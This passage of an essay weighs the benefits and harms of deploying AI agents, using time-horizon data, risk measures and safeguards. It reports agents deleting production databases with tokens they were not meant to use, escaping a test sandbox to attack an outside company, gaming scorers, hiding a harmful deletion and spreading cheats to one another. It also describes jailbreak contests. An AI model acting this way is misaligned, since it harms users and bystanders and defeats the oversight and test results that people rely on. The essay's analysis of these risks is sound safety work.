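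Whole-task tests also avoid assuming that steps succeed or fail independently, which was too pessimistic for the purchasing agent. The later steps of a purchase that started out routine were usually easy too, so more purchases succeeded than the formula predicted. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes can also succeed more often than its error rate per step would suggest.

Task length is easier to measure in time than in steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures it by the time a skilled person would need to do the task. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software.

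Half the time is not enough for the bug-fixing company. If the chance of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a horizon of h completes a task of length L with probability 0.5^(L/h). The longest task it can complete with probability p is then

L = h × log(p)/log(0.5)

An agent with a horizon of 27 hours would have a 90% success rate on tasks of about 4 hours and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 23 minutes. At the company's required rate of 92%, the task length is about 3¼ hours. Dividing a longer task into three-hour pieces would help only if someone checked each piece before the agent continued.

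METR's published figures for 80% success let us test whether the failure rate is constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists these figures for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Horizon at 50% | Predicted horizon at 80% | METR's horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

The assumption was too optimistic for both models. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If an agent can't do 10% of one-hour tasks at all, perhaps because they need a skill it lacks, giving it slightly shorter tasks of the same kind won't raise its success rate much above 90%. This variation could also explain why the independence assumption was too pessimistic for purchases, since many of the long purchases consisted of easy steps.

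METR fits a curve in which the log odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. GPT-5's two horizons determine the slope of its curve. The last column below applies that slope to a 27-hour horizon.

| Success rate | Longest task with a constant failure rate | Longest task with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
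| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The curve may have a different slope for newer models, and the figures for 99% are especially doubtful. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, points out that the curve is a convenient summary but does not describe how failures arise. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Choosing a 6-minute task over a 23-minute one might therefore make little difference to an agent's chance of success.

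The 50% horizons are uncertain too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Across that interval, assuming a constant failure rate, the longest task the model could complete with 90% success could be anywhere from 48 minutes to 10 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler 2026) found that if the human completion times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

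The rate of improvement is more certain. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% under every variation. Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. If that pace continues and the curve of success rate against task length keeps its shape, models will complete 90% of 27-hour tasks some months after they first complete half of them. The gap is about 10 months if the failure rate is constant, or 14 months if the curve has GPT-5's slope. A company whose tasks are slightly too long for today's agents should therefore repeat its tests within months.

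Some long tasks don't need such a high success rate. Suppose a 27-hour task is worth $2,700, a failure does $900 of harm and running the agent costs $540. The required success rate is (900 + 540)/(2,700 + 900), or 40%, so an agent that succeeds half the time is worth using. If the harm grew in proportion to the length of the task, to $24,300, the required rate would be 92% again.

Agents may do much worse on a company's own work than on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the estimates from scores on another index, so they are not METR's direct measurements. Naam also discusses the objection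 that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Still, with a gap this large, a company relying on the benchmark estimates could easily expect a benefit from a deployment that does harm. A company can instead test the agent on a sample of its own completed tasks, group them by how long they took people, and compare the success rate in each group with the rate it requires.

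## Why the method fails for open-ended agent tasks, and what is used instead

Suppose two agents fix bugs for the software company, and each succeeds on 99% of tasks. As before, a correct fix is worth $100, an ordinary wrong fix does $900 of harm and each run costs $20. All of agent A's failures are ordinary, but one in 100 of agent B's failures deletes the live database that customers depend on, at a cost of $1 million.

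| Per 10,000 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 correct fixes | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Ordinary failures | −$90,000 (100 failures) | −$89,100 (99 failures) |
| Deleted databases | 0 | −$1,000,000 (1 deletion) |
| Running cost | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Net gain | $700,000 | −$299,100 |

The company gains $70 per task with agent A and loses $30 with agent B. Net benefit handles this case correctly because the table lists every outcome with its frequency and cost. Agent B's failures cause $10,891 of harm on average, which raises its required success rate from 92% to 99.3%.

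The company would have trouble filling in the table. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of including no deletion, in which case the two agents would look the same. Deletion is also only one of the things an agent might do on an open-ended task, where it chooses its own steps and can use any files, passwords and tools it can reach.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing, it found that some login details did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

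To do this, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it also allowed deletions. With a single command to Railway, the hosting company, the agent took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it. The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless a user asked for them.

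The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026). He confirms the deletion and reports that Railway later recovered all the data. Crane says every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed and the process for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Deleting the volume from Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it, but Railway did not extend this to deletions by direct command until after the incident.

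A similar loss two months earlier had a different cause. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Alexey Grigorev explains how Claude Code deleted two and a half years of coursework from his teaching platform. He used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems according to a file recording what exists. He had left this file on his old computer, so the agent created duplicates of existing systems. While removing the duplicates, it loaded the old file and used Terraform to delete everything listed in it, including the real platform.

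After 24 hours, Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the data from a copy that Grigorev could not see. He blames himself for letting the agent run such commands without checking them. The agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the teaching platform, but he combined them to save $5 to $10 a month.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

Calculating net benefit requires a list of possible outcomes. The AI reviewer has four. Someone at PocketOS listing the outcomes of repairing the staging environment would probably have included a successful repair, a failed one and a broken staging environment. They would probably not have included car-rental firms losing their bookings, because that loss depended on an unrelated file, a token with too many permissions and backups stored with the original data.

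Adding a row for "other severe failures" does not help much, because the company has no basis for estimating their probability or harm until it knows what they might be.

### Tasks that people choose after seeing the system

A hospital can use past patients as a guide to future ones when it evaluates ADNEX, because the tumours patients have do not depend on how ADNEX performs. Chatrath and colleagues make the same assumption in READY, which treats cases as independent draws from a fixed population of tasks. This assumption fails for an open-ended agent, because users give it harder work once they see it succeed, and attackers look for whatever makes it fail.

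Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, held a contest in which people tried to make agents break their rules. About 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded. According to The Decoder, every system broke its own security guidelines.

Attacks also succeed against more recent models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) includes a contest from November 2026 in which 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the hardest model to break and 11.4% for the easiest. At 0.3%, an attacker whose attempts were independent would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000.

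The failure rate therefore depends on how many people attack the agent and how hard they try. It can also change suddenly if someone publishes a working attack, because others can repeat it. The rate the company measured before release then no longer applies.

### Harms of very different sizes

A single harm–benefit ratio works if most failures do roughly the same amount of harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted by severity. The table adds an invented cost for each category.

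| Severity | Share of reports | Assumed harm | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 40.7% | $0 | 0% |
| Minor (recoverable) | 38.1% | $100 | 0.1% |
| Significant (costly to recover from) | 17.1% | $10,000 | 4.9% |
| Severe (irreversible or critical) | 3.4% | $1,000,000 | 95.0% |

With these costs, the average harm is about $35,300 per incident, and one report in 30 accounts for nearly all of it. If a severe incident costs $100,000 instead, the average falls to $5,100. The result therefore depends most on the cost of a severe incident, which is the least certain figure in the table.

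The reports are unverified, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. The reports also don't include the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble, so nobody can use them to calculate a failure rate. They are better evidence of the range of harms than of how common each kind is.

Some harms also have no sensible price. A company can pay a customer for a day's lost business, but it cannot make a leaked medical record private again.

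### Copies that fail together

Programmers rarely make the same mistake at the same time, but an input that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others. This does not change the expected number of failures, but ten failures at once can do far more harm than ten separate ones, for instance if the agent that should restore deleted data has the same fault as the agent that deleted it.

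Agents can also influence each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, including cheats that had passed an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing one of these cheats.

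After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests agents one at a time and then deploys hundreds that share their work could therefore badly underestimate the failure rate.

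### Harm to outsiders

The company with the AI reviewer could include its customers' losses in the harm–benefit ratio because it knew who the customers were and roughly how much they would lose from a flaw. But an open-ended agent can harm people who have no connection to its task.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face, which was not part of the test, bore some of the harm without receiving the benefit, and nobody had asked what risk it would accept.

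### Successes that are really cheating

A net benefit calculation also assumes that a recorded success is a real one. Gray Swan's tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. A test that measured only the free space would have counted this as a success.

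The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are uncertain (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

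Cheating can inflate a success rate. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked the records of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5% with cheating and 26.1% without it. NIST, the American standards institute, had found cheating in 0.3% of records from the same benchmark, though it warned that its review tool could miss cases.

A much smaller amount of cheating could reverse the bug-fixing company's decision. If an agent passes 95% of its tests but 4% of those passes are cheats, its real success rate is about 91%, just below the required 92%. The undetected cheats may also do more harm than failures the tests catch, because nobody knows to repair them.

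Telling the agents not to cheat helped, but not enough. The strictest instructions in Kouremetis's study reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, yet four models cheated more when told not to. Asking an agent whether it cheated is also unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. All five models it analysed had tried to cheat. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that checked the runs may have missed some cases.

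### Capping the loss

A company can avoid many of these problems by limiting what the agent can do. It can restrict the agent to the staging environment, keep deleted data for 48 hours and set a spending limit. It then doesn't need to foresee every way the agent might fail, because it knows the most damage any failure can do.

Suppose these measures guarantee that no failure costs more than $5,000. The company can then assume that every failure costs the full $5,000. Under that assumption, an agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks still gains $99 − $50 − $20 = $29 per task. The required success rate is 5,020/5,100, or 98.4%, so both agent A and agent B are worth using.

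This addresses both database incidents well. With a token limited to staging, the PocketOS agent could not have deleted the production volume, and with a 48-hour delay, Crane could have restored it almost immediately. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block each dangerous command. A list of forbidden commands has the same weakness as a list of outcomes, because the agent may do something that neither list includes.

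The cap must also cover the combined loss from all copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies fail together and each loses $5,000, the company loses $5 million. The company could, for example, shut down every copy automatically once their combined losses in one day reach $20,000.

### Where caps stop working

A cap works only if it covers every route the agent could take. Railway's website had a 48-hour delay, but the PocketOS agent used a direct command that had no delay. In one of AISI's tests, an error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test's own systems. Good security stopped that model, but the ExploitGym agents did get out.

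How much the risk of a cap failing matters depends on how large the loss would be without the cap. If the cap fails once in a million tasks and each failure causes a $1 million loss, the expected cost is $1 per task, which the company can ignore. If each failure causes a $1 billion loss, the expected cost is $1,000 per task, far more than the agent earns. Caps therefore work best where the uncapped harm would be moderate.

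Some actions also cannot be undone. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that files tax returns, whose mistakes can lead to penalties or lawsuits. They propose letting agents work in a temporary copy of the whole system, so the company keeps the result only if it is good.

Current databases are not ready for the most demanding version of this idea. Ang and colleagues tested five on work that creates many temporary copies, and none completed the benchmark. In one search with 1,000 steps, one database completed 3% of the steps and another completed 17%. This is a problem for agents that try hundreds of alternatives, but a company that only wants to undo a mistake may need just one copy.

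Outside services are a more basic obstacle, because restoring a database doesn't recall an email or cancel a payment. The service would have to offer a way to undo the action, or the company would have to let the agent practise on a simulation that may differ from the real service.

Undoing actions doesn't help with leaked information either. Ang and colleagues therefore suggest having the database enforce rules about where data may go, and they found that such rules slowed queries very little. But an agent can combine answers that are harmless separately. If it asks for a department's total travel expenses, and then for the total without one employee, the difference reveals what that employee spent. Preventing this requires tracking information through the agent's whole task, including the parts outside the database.

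Finally, restrictions reduce the benefit. Grigorev's agents can no longer run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and carries it out himself. If a similar check cost the bug-fixing company $30 per task, agent A's gain would fall from $70 to $40, which is still worthwhile. But an agent that negotiates with suppliers or tests the security of live networks might be nearly useless if it couldn't take irreversible actions.

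### A ceiling on the probability of a named event

When a company can't cap a harm or put a price on it, it can limit the harm's probability instead. It names an event, such as the permanent loss of customer data, and sets a maximum probability for it. It rejects every option that exceeds that maximum, however large the benefit, then chooses the remaining option with the highest net benefit.

In aviation, for example, the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Running day and night, 1,000 copies of an agent would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours.

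Rabanser and colleagues also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could still have a high average. To score safety, they multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtract the result from 1. This severity scale is too narrow for open-ended tasks, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score as one that commits a catastrophic violation in 1%.

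A ceiling doesn't require a severity scale, but someone still has to specify the event it applies to. A broad description is safer than a narrow one. A ceiling on "permanent loss of customer data" would cover both a deleted database and an overwritten backup, while a ceiling on deletions might miss the overwritten backup.

### Limiting the average loss in the worst cases

A ceiling does not distinguish between a bad event and one ten times worse. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, does. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For the two bug-fixing agents, 1% of 10,000 tasks is 100 tasks, which is exactly the number of failures. Ignoring running costs, the figures are:

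- Agent A: $90,000/100 = $900
- Agent B: ($89,100 + $1,000,000)/100 = $10,891

If the company sets a limit of $2,000, agent A passes and agent B fails. But both agents would pass a rule that at most 1% of tasks may do $900 or more of harm, because that rule doesn't limit how far the harm can exceed $900.

The result depends on the share of cases that counts as "worst".

| Worst share of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
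|---|---|---|
| 5% | $180 | $2,178 |
| 1% | $900 | $10,891 |
| 0.01% | $900 | $1,000,000 |

CVaR can also account for copies that fail together. Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance per week of a failure that costs $10,000. The expected loss is $10,000 per week whether or not the copies fail together. But the average loss in the worst 1% of weeks is about $44,000 if the failures are independent, and $1 million if all the copies fail in the same weeks. A company that could survive the first loss but not the second should care about the difference, even though net benefit is the same.

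A CVaR limit, like a ceiling, rules out options regardless of their benefits, which are used only to choose among the options that remain. Chatrath and colleagues allow either rule as an optional constraint in READY. Both rules miss failures that did not occur in testing, so the company would have to add plausible disasters to the calculation by hand.

### Staged release

Another approach is to release the agent gradually and decide in advance what would stop the release. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from an isolated pilot to real work. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves. Each stage could therefore give the agent more freedom as well as more tasks. It might at first only suggest fixes, later apply them to a copy of the software, and finally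 change the live version.

Suppose the first stage consists of 100 real tasks, and the company stops if more than eight fail. An agent with a true success rate of 85% would fail this test 97% of the time, while one with a rate of 95% would fail it only 6% of the time. The company should set the rule beforehand, because people who have already invested in a release will be tempted to explain away a ninth failure.

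Rare failures usually don't show up in the early stages. If the second stage has 1,000 tasks, agent B has only a 10% chance of deleting a database during the first two stages. Stopping agent B after its first deletion would still lose money on average, because by then it would have completed an average of 10,000 tasks and earned about $701,000, less than the $1 million the deletion costs.

Staged release is more useful when the company can tolerate the first failure and learn from it. The PocketOS incident led Railway to add an undo period for all its customers. Staged release is weaker against harms that take months to appear, or attackers who wait for the full release.

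Unlike a ceiling, a staged release can account for benefits directly, because delaying deployment means losing some of them. If the company has 10,000 bugs a month and gives agent A only 1% of them for the first month, it gives up 9,900 × $70 = $693,000. That is a lot to pay for one more month of evidence if the losses the agent can cause are already capped, but it may be worth paying if a mistake could ruin the company.

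### Thresholds for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models decide whether to release a model before anyone knows all its uses, so they cannot add up the benefits and harms of each use. Their frameworks instead set thresholds for what a model can do.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Under the company's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it deploys the model, and at Critical it also needs safeguards during development.

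These definitions do not depend on the size of the benefit, so a model that might help cure a disease reaches High at the same point as one that writes advertisements. Under the framework, however, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a model with High capabilities and no comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This rule is a kind of comparator, but it concerns the harm that would occur without OpenAI's model and leaves out the good the model might do.

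The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its July 2025 safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should define measurable tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also use measures such as risk estimates. A developer may go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable with a margin for error. The Code does not require an estimate of benefits to define the tiers. Each developer must justify what it counts as acceptable, so two developers could set different limits.

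### Absolute limits and the cost of not deploying

One argument for limits that no benefit can override is that weighing expected benefit against expected harm is too uncertain to trust. Suppose an agent earns $70 per task but could cause a $1 billion disaster. If the probability of disaster is 1 in 100 million per task, the expected harm is $10 and the company should use the agent. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10,000 and the company should not. When nobody can tell which estimate is closer, a developer that wants to release the agent can easily choose the lower one. A fixed limit is harder for the developer to argue away, especially if someone else sets it.

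Consent is another reason the method fails. A patient accepts the risk of a needless biopsy for the chance of finding her own cancer, but Hugging Face had no such prospect from OpenAI's test. A large profit for the developer doesn't make up for irreversible harm to people who gain nothing.

The main objection is that refusing to deploy can also cause severe harm. Suppose programmers accidentally delete a production database once in 5,000 tasks and an agent does so once in 10,000. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 would rule out the agent, so over 100,000 tasks the company would expect 20 deletions instead of 10. RAND's study of automated vehicles found the same danger in waiting for nearly perfect cars, because human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes in the meantime.

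A ceiling also implies a dollar cost for the event, even if nobody states one. With a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, the company must reject agent B, giving up about $701,000 in other gains for each deletion it prevents. That is sensible if a deletion costs $1 million. If good backups reduce the cost to $50,000, the same ceiling loses the company about $651,000 for each deletion it prevents.

Ang and colleagues observe that one memorable failure can put people off automation out of proportion to its likelihood. They conclude that developers need to limit the worst outcomes, because better average reliability will not persuade anyone. They may be right about how people behave, but this does not show that people are right to refuse automation. A company makes its customers worse off if it rejects a safer agent because the agent's rare failures are more frightening than the familiar failures of staff.

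The objection to an absolute limit is strongest for events that already happen. For these, the limit should be relative: an agent may not make the event more likely than it is now. This rule would allow an agent that halves the number of deletions. But it would forbid any risk of a harm that only the new system could cause, such as an unprecedented route to mass casualties, because the current rate is zero. An absolute limit is easier to defend for such harms, particularly if they are irreversible and outsiders would bear them. Whoever sets the limit should still estimate the benefits lost, since a ceiling ten times stricter may save almost no one and keep a useful system out of service for years.
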